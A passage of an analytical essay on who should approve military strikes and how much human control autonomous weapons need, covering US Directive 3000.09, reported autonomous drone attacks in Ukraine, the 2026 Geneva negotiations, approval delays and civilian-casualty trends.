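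In a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, for example, he would accept "weapons free" or "weapons tight" against warships, but in the centre of Tehran he would require "weapons hold" and a human decision on every attack. Ramos disagrees with him about principle but reaches a very similar position on attacks at sea and in cities.

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt set out a more careful legal version of this position in 2013. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who rejects it, summarises it in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) as holding that the operators who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what follows, including for the precautions they should have taken. On this view, the law does not require anyone to know each victim in advance. An artillery commander who shells a wood full of enemy troops, for example, doesn't know who is behind which tree. A decision made in advance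 may even be better than one made on the spot, because the commander can consult lawyers and is not under fire.

This argument is right that a person can decide about a group of attacks at once, but the commander's order may change meaning when engineers translate it into software. Under "weapons tight", a crew knows from its training what counts as identifying an aircraft as hostile. In an autonomous weapon, engineers have to turn that into a number, such as the level of confidence the software must reach before it attacks. A commander who does not know that number, or how the software behaves in fog, does not know exactly what they have approved.

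The commander also has to judge correctly whether the surroundings are simple. The Taiwan Strait is a busy shipping route in peacetime, and merchant ships might still be there when a war began, though Thibeau calls telling targets apart there "nearly trivial". Telling targets apart can also be hard in the air. In 1994, American pilots shot down two of their own army's helicopters over northern Iraq, although the airspace was uncluttered and the pilots were under no threat.

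### Control spread over the process

Ekelhof thinks the debate is based on too narrow a view of control. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that armed forces control violence mainly through the many people who plan, check, approve and carry out an attack, each of whom controls part of it, rather than through one operator's control of one weapon. Judging whether people control an autonomous weapon would therefore require looking at the whole process, not just the moment of attack.

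The B-2 that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had a crew, so by the usual terms a human was in the loop. But the crew had not picked the building, and they were unlikely to see anything from the aircraft that showed it was the wrong one. An unmanned aircraft with the same coordinates would have made the same mistake. Preventing it would have required better work by the analysts.

The same strike also shows the weakness of relying on a process, since everyone who approved it used the same mistaken identification. Ekelhof accurately describes how modern forces work, but that description doesn't set a standard for meaningful human control. A government could replace one person after another with software and claim each time that control remained elsewhere in the process.

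Her approach could become a standard if it came with a test. A named person would have to check each fact that makes an attack acceptable, recently enough for the check to still hold. In the invented example, someone must confirm each of three facts: the truck belongs to the enemy, the houses are empty, and no friendly patrol is near. A weapon that searches for two hours fails this test unless somebody keeps watching the houses, because they may not be empty ten minutes after the check. The truck doesn't need the same watching, since it will still belong to the enemy when the search ends.

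### Subordinates and machines

People who favour deciding in advance often treat the launch of an autonomous weapon as another act of delegation. Thibeau says commanders already control fire by human troops through "an identical framework". If he is right, anyone who trusts a sergeant with a "weapons free" order should also trust a well-tested machine with one.

A sergeant can question an order. The gunship crew above Takur Ghar refused a clearance to fire, partly because they doubted the authority of the headquarters that gave it. Some pilots in Syria refused to drop bombs for Talon Anvil. Engineers can build a limited version of this ability into a machine. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to break off an attack or get more input from an operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area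 and other limits its commander intended. But the weapon will do this only in situations that somebody foresaw, and few engineers would have planned for doubt about which headquarters was in charge.

A subordinate can also notice that the purpose of an order has lapsed, and mission command depends on this. Suppose a brigade launches an autonomous drone against gun trucks in a valley to protect a platoon, and the platoon then withdraws. A human crew would ask whether there was still any reason to attack. The drone would keep searching until it found a truck or its time ran out, unless someone could reach it by radio. Strict time limits reduce the danger, but they stop the weapon at a set time, whether or not the attack still serves a purpose.

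Armed forces can punish a subordinate, and people who may have to explain a strike have a reason to be careful that a machine lacks. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN expert group, welcomed language in the group's draft under which nobody can transfer responsibility to machines. Responsibility would then rest with the commander, the operator and perhaps the manufacturer. How the law would divide it among them is a separate problem.

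The comparison doesn't always favour the human. Soldiers get tired, frightened and vengeful, and an officer may call an attack self-defence to avoid a check, as Talon Anvil allegedly did. A machine has no motive to lie about why it fired. But a hundred drones with the same software may all make the same mistake, while a hundred sergeants probably would not. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that systems which learn can reach a goal in ways their designers did not foresee, so they shouldn't be pictured as very literal-minded soldiers.

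Giving an order to a machine is a different kind of act from giving one to a sergeant. This need not rule out autonomous weapons, but a commander should set tighter limits for a machine than for a sergeant, whose judgement makes up for what the order leaves out.

### Mines, homing missiles and ship defences

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that armed forces have long used weapons that can't question an order. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it. A homing missile may pick out its target after launch, when nobody can call it back. Many warships carry guns that can automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. If these weapons are acceptable, the inability to question an order cannot be a decisive objection to autonomous weapons.

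Mines are a bad precedent for this purpose. They are the clearest case of a weapon that stays active after the reason for placing it has gone, and most countries have joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the people they strike applies much the same reasoning to newer weapons.

Homing missiles and ship defences are better precedents, but they support only autonomous weapons with similar limits. A person walking at five kilometres an hour covers about 40 metres during a missile's 30-second flight, but ten kilometres in two hours. The approver's information about civilians is therefore still roughly accurate when the missile arrives, but may be useless after a drone has spent an afternoon searching. A ship's gun may stay switched on for hours, but it fires at objects flying towards the ship, and the crew is on board to watch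 it and has good reason to want it to work properly.

US policy treats the three differently. The Department of Defense directive does not cover mines. It counts homing missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. It counts defences of ships and bases as autonomous, but exempts them from the special review for such weapons if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment, not people.

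### Reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have reasons to want autonomous drones, mainly because each jams the other's radio links. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones there can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cuts off the operator. The earlier argument about lost links applies very differently to these drones, because the decision passes to the platoon leader when a platoon loses contact with headquarters, but a drone cut off from its operator has no person to take over.

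Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes two attacks in which he believes autonomous weapons have already killed people. In the first, in about 2024, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Kokhanovskyy knows the equipment but also sells drones, and his statement is weak evidence of what the software selected. If he meant it literally, the attackers relied on the field containing only enemy soldiers, so they chose a place to attack but hardly chose the targets within it.

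The evidence for the second case is better. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and was steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

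The wreckage is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone, but weaker evidence that the drone selected the people it killed, since on this account it crashed on the way to something else. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But if they chose the tanks at one petrol station, they selected a target much as someone who fires a homing missile does. If the drone could attack any fuel tank it recognised, it was autonomous even by a strict definition. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

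The July attack is useful to the argument about control either way, because nobody could see the drone's view or call off the attack. A human pilot might have seen the building or the people and pulled away.

### Which level of command?

None of the three standards names a rank, but each one favours some levels of command over others.

| Standard | What people must decide | Who could decide it |
|---|---|---|
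| A person judges each attack | Whether to strike this target now | Anyone with a current view of the target, including a platoon leader or drone operator |
| The commander decides in advance | Type of target, area, time and weapons control status | A commander with authority over every attack that those limits allow |
| Control is spread over the process | Different questions at different stages | Several people, from the officials who approve the weapon to the crew that launches it |

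If a person must judge each attack on fresh information, the natural choice is often someone junior, such as Ramos, who was leading a platoon. A general can meet the standard by watching the video, but only for a few strikes at a time. People who want to keep humans in control of weapons may therefore disagree with people who want to keep approval at senior levels.

A decision to strike that is made in advance should usually go to a higher level of command. Suppose the brigade in the invented example wants to release a drone that will attack any gun truck it finds within three kilometres during the next two hours. The staff cannot make an ordinary collateral damage estimate, because there is no aim point yet.

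The safest rule would be that whoever sets the limits must have the authority to approve the most dangerous attack those limits permit. If the three kilometres include inhabited houses, the request goes to the theatre commander, as it would for a single strike there. If the brigade redraws the area to cover only empty desert, its own commander can approve it. This would give staffs a reason to draw tight limits, since loose ones would delay approval. Advocates of speed would dislike the rule because it would also make autonomous weapons slower to use near civilians.

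When control is spread over the process, having a senior officer approve a strike may achieve little if a junior analyst has already settled everything that matters. The officials who approve a weapon's design also have some control over every later strike with it. Spreading control in this way does not point to one rank that should approve strikes.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It dates from 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. The Arms Control Association complained that the new version still did not explain what levels are appropriate. The American think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase did not change and has been central to the US position at the UN.

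The US Department of Defense does specify who must approve the weapon itself. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development, and two under secretaries and the vice chairman must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends and that its design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in an urgent case.

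The directive sets no level of command for approving a strike. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and combatant commanders must use each weapon as officials approved it. Three of the most senior people in the Pentagon may have to approve a new autonomous weapon, but nothing in the directive stops a sergeant from launching one. Ordinary rules of engagement would have to set who may launch one. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

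The directive does little to regulate the non-kinetic attacks that commanders usually reserve for high-level approval. It does not cover autonomous cyber tools, so one that picked its own targets would not need approval under the directive. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would presumably include many jammers, do not need the senior review. Other rules still govern cyber attacks and jamming.

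The definitions matter because only autonomous weapons need the senior review. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selects individual targets or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. Choosing a type of target, such as a model of tank, is not enough, though many people would call such a weapon semi-autonomous. A commander who sets only a target type, an area and a time is therefore using an autonomous weapon under US policy, even though Thibeau would say that the commander has made the decision.

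By July 2026 these definitions were in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that they needed only an update, though he saw the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. The existing text could cause arguments because the directive counts a homing missile as semi-autonomous if procedures make it likely that its seeker will find only the selected targets, but does not give a minimum probability or a maximum area. As seekers search for longer and over more ground, a manufacturer could keep calling its weapon a homing missile long after most people would call it autonomous.

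### Pressure to relax the rules

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV, the document foresees a move from systems in which a person starts an action to ones in which AI starts it and people monitor it. It says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but it also warns against relying on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

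A presidential memorandum in June then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of Directive 3000.09 since. In December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new command that Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. If the command operates weapons as well as developing them, someone will have to decide whether its own commander or the regional one approves their use.

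British officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's summary of a Financial Times report in June 2026. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates. Semafor's summary is very short, and it is evidence of a discussion among officials, not of a new British policy.

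The official's argument is also incomplete. An enemy that leaves out human approval may gain speed, but speed matters much more when missiles are approaching a ship than when the target is a bridge. A government could relax its rule for missile defense and keep it for strikes on targets such as bridges, which would be close to what both Ramos and Thibeau recommend.

### The text agreed in Geneva

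Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

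According to the ICRC's paper, the draft that went into the final session prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for human judgement and control, listed practical measures to achieve them, and required realistic testing. The drafters had already removed the provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and the draft did not ban targeting people. Many campaigners considered the final version weaker still. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it heavily watered down.

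None of these accounts mentions a level of command. The drafts came closest with the phrase "chain of human command and control", which could describe a chain of any length. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair had earlier replaced "user" with "operator" in the draft. "Operator" suggests the person at the controls and less easily includes a commander who orders an attack from a distance, though negotiators may have had other reasons for the change.

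When the group finished, Turkey said that the text's references to control and judgement create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. This is a version of the position that commanders can decide in advance. Since states agreed on the text by consensus, those that want a person to judge each attack can presumably read it their own way too.

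Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the text covers human control before and during deployment but does not adequately address a drone that loses its link. Human control is then limited to what people decided before launch, and they may have shown the software a type of target without ever seeing the one it attacks. He wants obligations on states and liability for manufacturers. A simpler remedy, for attacks near civilians, would be to require a drone that loses its link to break off unless a person had already selected the particular target. Forces that face constant jamming would resist even this requirement.

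### The November conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Turkey had also said in September that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

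Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes the last night in detail. Most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on Saturday, the text contained only a proposal to "negotiate" an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

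The result gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that a month earlier, 163 states had supported a call in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument.

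Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a new process outside the convention, where Russia or the United States could not block an agreement. Governments in such a process could probably agree on stricter rules, including the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and some of the largest arms producers are among the states most opposed to binding rules.

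## How much of the delay comes from approval

Speed is the most common reason for letting junior officers approve strikes and for leaving some attacks to machines. If a target will be gone in ten minutes, waiting six for a general's approval leaves only four for everything else. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the time between spotting a target and hitting it approval takes up. Soldiers and journalists have published timings for whole strikes and for several of their parts, but hardly any for approval alone.

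### Where the minutes go

Identifying the target, passing on its position, making safety checks, approving the strike and getting the weapon there all take time, but these steps often overlap. If a drone needs ten minutes to reach a truck, and the brigade commander takes six minutes to decide while it flies, removing the approval step won't make the drone arrive any sooner.

Passing on a target's position can take a long time. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003), Major General Daniel Leaf of the US Air Force compared two training flights from shortly after the Kosovo war. British Harrier pilots took about ten minutes to find a target from spoken directions that led them from one landmark to the next. American F-16 pilots, who received the position over a simple data link, took less than one minute. Two flights with different aircraft are weak evidence, but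 the roughly nine minutes saved had nothing to do with who held authority to approve a strike.

Some units still pass coordinates by voice. In ERR News' *Drone operators' focus shifts from artillery to taking out Russian infantry* (2026), the deputy commander of a Ukrainian drone unit says his crews' speed depends on how quickly he can read the coordinates over the radio. He would not give a time because the enemy follows the news, which may be one reason such figures are scarce. Mukhina's *Ukraine’s new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (2026) describes a Ukrainian app meant to remove this radio step. One operator with a tablet assigns targets directly to drone crews.

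Safety checks can take even longer. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) recounts six months with a Ukrainian team that flew small attack drones, using goggles to see where they were going. In the best conditions, a strike took about 15 minutes from the first request to impact, but conditions were often worse. As many as a dozen teams shared a handful of radio frequencies, and a team sometimes waited up to half an hour for one to become free. When the Ukrainians switched on their own jammers, the drones might stay on the ground for several hours. A well-trained mortar crew could hit a target in under five minutes.

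A strike that waited the full half hour for a frequency would have taken about 45 minutes, two-thirds of it spent on keeping friendly drones from interfering with one another. A sergeant with complete authority to attack would have waited just as long for a frequency. Jajcay does not time approval separately. He measures from the request, and at least some requests came from higher command, so someone may have approved those targets before the timing began.

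Clearing airspace also delays artillery. In a US Army exercise, launchers fired about 1,350 rockets in more than 450 missions, all of which needed clearance because the rockets would pass through airspace that aircraft might be using. In *Thoughts on Division Fires in the LSCO Fight*, Longo, Anderson and colleagues propose raising the height below which ground units can fire without asking for clearance, from a typical 20,000 feet to 60,000. More than 90 percent of the rockets stayed below 60,000 feet. They expect the change to save "critical minutes" but do not measure how many. Crewed aircraft would also have to ask the Army before entering that airspace, which would shift some of the delay to pilots.

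The time a weapon takes to reach its target varies most. Near Kupiansk in December 2025, a Ukrainian team launched its drones within a few minutes, and they reached Russian soldiers about four minutes later, according to The Kyiv Independent. Ukraine's K-2 brigade sends larger drones after supply trucks far behind the Russian lines. One of its officers says in Radio Svoboda's *Донецьк, Луганськ, Крим* (2026) that these flights used to take 20 to 30 minutes but now take 40 to 80 minutes, because the crews have to fly further and search harder.

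Much of that flight happens before anyone has found a target. AP (2026) describes pilots watching a road through the drone's camera until a vehicle appears, then sending the drone diving at it. Little except the dive remains after the sighting, so six minutes of approval would be nearly the whole delay between sighting and strike, and the vehicle might well escape. The brigade presumably avoids this by approving such targets beforehand, or by having someone in the room who can approve a strike at once.

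Approval therefore accounts for a larger share of the delay when armed forces keep weapons close to likely targets, even if it takes no longer. Its share shrinks as the distance grows, and faster approval can't make up for a long flight. Leaf pointed out that no data link can produce a nine-minute attack if the aircraft is 20 minutes away.

### Timings of approval alone

One published average measures approval time alone. In the Kosovo war of 1999, more than a dozen countries voted on possible targets, and each target took 14 days to approve on average, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That average must mostly describe planned strikes on fixed targets, such as bridges and headquarters buildings. It can hardly describe attacks on the tanks and trucks that pilots hunted from the air, since some of those pilots could approve attacks themselves.

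Brigadier General Cogbill and Wes Bryant gave ranges from hours to weeks. These are estimates from experience, not averages from records, and they also seem to include the time staffs spent preparing the request. The ninety-second Ukrainian fire mission is at the other extreme.

Officers argue most about cases between these extremes, in which a brigade or division in a large war wants to hit a gun or a vehicle before it moves. Nobody appears to have published how long approval takes in such cases, separately from identification and safety checks, so claims that approval is the main bottleneck, or that it adds almost no delay, are impressions.

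### An illustration: targets that leave

Invented numbers can at least show what would follow if approval took a given time. Suppose a strike takes 20 minutes from detection to impact, six of them for approval, with no overlap between the steps. Suppose targets stay in place for ten minutes on average after detection, and a target still in place is equally likely to leave in the next minute however long it has been there. The time a target stays then follows an exponential distribution, and the share of targets still in place *t* minutes after detection is e^(−*t*/10), where e is about 2.718.

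| Change | Minutes to impact | Targets still there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 14% |
| Remove approval | 14 | 25% |
| Halve the other steps | 13 | 27% |
| Do both | 7 | 50% |

Removing the six minutes of approval nearly doubles the number of targets hit, so advocates of delegation are right that a few minutes can matter a great deal. But a minute saved at any other step has the same effect, so halving the other 14 minutes increases the number of hits slightly more and keeps the approver in place.

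Delegation would also save less time than the table suggests, because a junior officer still needs time to decide. If a brigade commander took two minutes over a request that previously took six minutes to go up to division and back, the strike would take 16 minutes and catch 20 percent of targets. But a commander can delegate approval with one order, while halving the other steps might require new radios, software and aircraft, and some steps can't be halved however much is spent.

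The results also depend on how long targets stay in place, and the delay doesn't matter for fixed targets such as bridges. If targets stayed for an hour on average, the unchanged 20-minute process would catch 72 percent of them. Removing approval would raise this to 79 percent, and halving the time taken by all the other steps instead would raise it to 81 percent.

Real targets may not leave at random either. An artillery crew that knows the enemy is watching may fire and then drive off on a fixed schedule. If every target left after exactly ten minutes, neither removing approval nor halving the time taken by the other steps would be enough to catch any of them, but doing both would catch them all. An army that tried only delegation could then see no improvement and wrongly conclude that approval did not matter.

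### An illustration: requests that queue

The six minutes in that example were fixed, but a request to a busy approver may wait much longer than its review takes. Suppose a general needs five minutes on average to review a request, and can therefore handle 12 an hour. Ten arrive each hour. Requests still queue because they come at random, sometimes several at once, and some take much longer than five minutes to review. Under the standard model of such a queue, the average time from request to answer, in minutes, is 60 divided by the difference between the two hourly rates, which here is 60 ÷ (12 − 10), or 30 minutes. The review takes five of those minutes, and the request waits in the queue for the other 25.

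The wait rises steeply as the general gets busier. It averages an hour when 11 requests arrive each hour, and the queue keeps growing when 12 or more do.

Suppose the general delegates to five brigade commanders, who each receive two requests an hour and review them at the same speed. The average falls to 60 ÷ (12 − 2), or six minutes. This improvement comes from having five approvers instead of one, so it isn't a strong argument for delegating to lower levels. If five officers at the general's headquarters took requests from a single shared queue, the average would be about five minutes, because one of them would nearly always be free. Even two officers sharing a queue would average about six.

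A shared queue does better because brigades are not all busy at the same time. When each brigade has its own approver, one commander can have four requests waiting while another has none. A headquarters can also move an urgent request to the front, so that a strike on a truck about to drive off doesn't wait behind one on a bridge.

An advocate of delegation can fairly answer that the brigade commanders are already in place, while the headquarters would have to find four more officers whom the general trusts, and that the brigade commanders can keep approving attacks if the link to headquarters fails. But these points are about staffing and communications. When General Townsend relied on colonels in the strike cells, he lowered the rank of the approver, but he also added approvers to existing operations rooms.

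Slightly faster reviews can also shorten the wait considerably. If the lone general reviewed each request in four minutes instead of five, the average wait would fall from 30 minutes to 12. Staff could save more time by sending clear, complete requests that are quicker to review than by arguing for the general to be cut out.

### What happens when brigades shorten the chain

The 1st Brigade of the US 82nd Airborne Division faced a queue of this kind while preparing for and taking part in Operation Epic Fury, an American operation in the Middle East in 2026. A member of the brigade describes its methods in War on the Rocks. Junior paratroopers with less than a year's experience of this work watched drone video, wrote the target's grid coordinates in notebooks, and passed them by voice through several command posts. The brigade then set up "quick-fire channels" to send missions directly to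 the firing units. This shortened the process, but traffic piled up at the receiving end, where soldiers had more missions to handle and a more congested network.

The time saved by a quick-fire channel is also hard to attribute to any one cause. Removing a command post from the chain removes both a voice relay and any check or approval its staff used to make. The unit might have become just as fast by keeping the approver and sending the coordinates digitally.

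The brigade tried to do that as well. Its soldiers spent about 3,500 working hours connecting drones, software and guns, which is close to two people's full-time work for a year. The resulting system was only partly digital and too slow for combat. Operators still had to correct translation errors in the data and then send it to the guns by hand.

In this account, the delay from approval comes mainly from getting permission to connect one computer system to another. Small changes in how data travelled took weeks to coordinate, sometimes with offices in the Pentagon. The article therefore recommends letting brigade commanders spend up to $50,000 at a time on software and equipment, and letting division commanders approve the connections. It would not change who can approve strikes. One brigade is a small sample, and the article acknowledges that the 25th Infantry Division has demonstrated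 a fully digital system, though with far more money and technical help.

*Centralized vs. Decentralized Fires in the Brigade Combat Team* (Redmond, 2025) draws on trainers with experience of a combined 70 exercises at the US Army's National Training Center in California. They found that most brigades keep artillery tightly centralised and send requests through the brigade's fires staff and the artillery battalion. A brigade that first tries direct links between observers and guns at the training centre will probably fail, and its commanders then trust the method less.

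Redmond blames the delay on poor training and insufficient planning. Direct links work when the brigade's staff have already marked out areas and airspace where the guns may fire without asking, and have told observers which targets matter and when to attack them. Otherwise, the observer still has to call for clearance. If an order delegated authority without this preparation, a battery commander would be entitled to fire but would still have to radio to ask where the helicopters were. Much of the speed that people credit to delegation may come from work that a higher headquarters did the day before.

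### NATO's output in Libya

During its 2011 air campaign in Libya, NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day, although it faced a fairly weak state. Hart (2025), in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, attributes this partly to a shortage of aircraft and partly to NATO's targeting system, which had too few trained specialists, handled data too slowly, and suffered from legal and political friction between allies. Only the friction has much to do with approval, and Hart does not estimate how much it contributed. He recommends cloud computing, artificial intelligence and authority delegated in advance. He advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing, so he has an interest in part of what he recommends.

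Daily output is a poor measure of delay, because a headquarters that takes 14 days to process each target can still finish 25 a day if it works on 350 at once. That delay would matter little for factories, but missile launchers could move before the headquarters had finished processing them.

Output is also hard to compare between wars. In May 2026 the K-2 brigade launched 800 drones from a single room, and 650 of them hit their intended targets, about 21 a day, according to AP. That rate is close to NATO's figure for a whole country. But a small drone aimed at a fuel truck on a military supply road needs far less study than a large bomb aimed at a building in a city.

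### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone systems as an operational risk. At first sight, the memo seems to turn the argument for faster strike approval into policy. Its title refers to accelerating the "employment" of these systems, and *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth's promise that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones.

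These delays come before a soldier has a working system to fire. ExecutiveGov lists four causes: permission to connect equipment to military networks, access to radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews. The memo is meant to cut network approval from months to days or weeks for systems that have passed their tests. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed.

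Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the person who made it must tell the defense secretary's office. A 30-day deadline would not help a soldier with a drone overhead. The Pentagon's announcement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged.

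In his corrected counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, Hegseth tells officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrections concerned which lawyers handle the reviews, and gave nobody new permission to fire.

In December 2025, Hegseth signed separate guidance on permission to act against drones over American bases. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* describes the guidance as giving commanders on the ground the discretion to defend their airspace. Smith (2026) reports in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* that under the new rules commanders no longer have to confine defensive action to the base's boundary.

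Armed forces could still apply the memo's idea of recording delay to strikes. They would need to be careful about incentives, since an officer who has to explain refusals but not approvals has a reason to approve. They would also need to record when each request arrived, when the staff finished their checks, and when the approver answered. The gap between the last two times would show how long approval alone took.

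## Whether lower approval leads to more wrongful deaths

The delay from requiring senior approval matters less if senior approvers stop enough bad strikes. Critics of delegation usually assume they do, and cite campaigns in which civilian deaths rose after generals delegated the power to approve strikes.

Wrongful deaths can rise simply because there are more strikes. A campaign's total is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of wrongful deaths per strike, and delegating approval may change either figure. Delegating approval may also save lives, since troops sometimes die while waiting for permission to fire.

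Suppose a force with senior approvers carries out 500 strikes. Two percent of them hit the wrong people, and each of those strikes kills three, so 30 people are wrongly killed. The force then delegates approval and carries out 2,000 strikes.

| Who approves | Strikes | Share that hit the wrong people | Wrongful deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officers | 500 | 2% | 30 |
| Junior officers, equally accurate | 2,000 | 2% | 120 |
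| Junior officers, twice as accurate | 2,000 | 1% | 60 |
| Junior officers, half as accurate | 2,000 | 4% | 240 |

If letting junior officers approve strikes leads to four times as many strikes, wrongful deaths also quadruple at the same error rate. Even if the junior officers make half as many mistakes per strike, wrongful deaths double. An army spokesman who said that strikes had become safer and a human rights group that said more civilians were dying could then both be telling the truth.

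Whether those deaths count against delegation depends on what the extra 1,500 strikes achieved. The force may have been right to delegate if the strikes destroyed guns that would have killed 200 people, but not if they hit targets that hardly mattered. Nobody can observe the deaths a strike prevents, so this part of the argument relies on estimates.

Not every civilian death is wrongful, because the law of war tolerates some. A death is wrongful if, for example, the attackers carelessly mistook a civilian for a fighter or knew that the harm would be excessive. Published counts of civilian deaths don't separate the wrongful ones from the rest, and they often differ on the total.

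### Iraq and Syria, 2015 to 2017

In late 2015, General MacFarland gained authority over many of the riskier strikes on Islamic State. From about September 2016, colonels in the strike cells could approve strikes. That December, according to AP, American advisers near the front in Mosul no longer had to send every request through the strike cell in Baghdad.

In April 2016, Colonel Warren, the coalition's spokesman, said that delegating approval of strikes "does not translate to more civilian casualties," according to Military Times. He expected it only to make strikes faster.

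Figures from the US air command and from Airwars, a British group that compiles reports of civilian deaths from local and other public sources, allow a rough check. Aircraft released 28,696 weapons in 2015 and 30,743 in 2016, the first full year of wider authority, an increase of only 7 percent. The large increase in civilian deaths came a year later.

| Year | Weapons released | Civilian deaths (Airwars' minimum) | Deaths per 100 weapons |
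|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30,743 | 1,243 | 4 |
| 2017 | 39,577 | 3,923 | 10 |

More bombing explains only a small part of this increase, because deaths per weapon more than doubled. But 2017 was also the year of the fighting in western Mosul and Raqqa, where Islamic State kept civilians from leaving. Donald Trump's administration, which took office that January, wanted a faster campaign. Airwars' count includes deaths from artillery, but the table's second column omits the tens of thousands of shells that US Marines fired at Raqqa. MacFarland's officers had also been approving riskier strikes for about a year before the rate jumped. The timing fits city fighting better than delegation, though the change of December 2016 could still have contributed.

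The worst case supports that reading. On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped one 500-pound bomb on two snipers on a roof in the al-Jadidah district of Mosul. The building collapsed and more than 100 civilians died. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed inside. They also found that neither the Iraqi troops who requested the strike nor the coalition officers who approved it knew that families were sheltering there. Bad weather had kept surveillance aircraft from watching the area for the previous two days. A general would have lacked the same footage, although a cautious one might have asked about the gap.

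### Israel's order of 7 October 2023

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel's high command issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, a few hours after Hamas attacked. The order gave mid-ranking officers the authority to strike thousands of militants and military sites in Gaza that had not been a priority in earlier wars. These targets included the lowest-ranking fighters, and officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In previous wars, according to the Times, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five civilians, and rarely ten or more.

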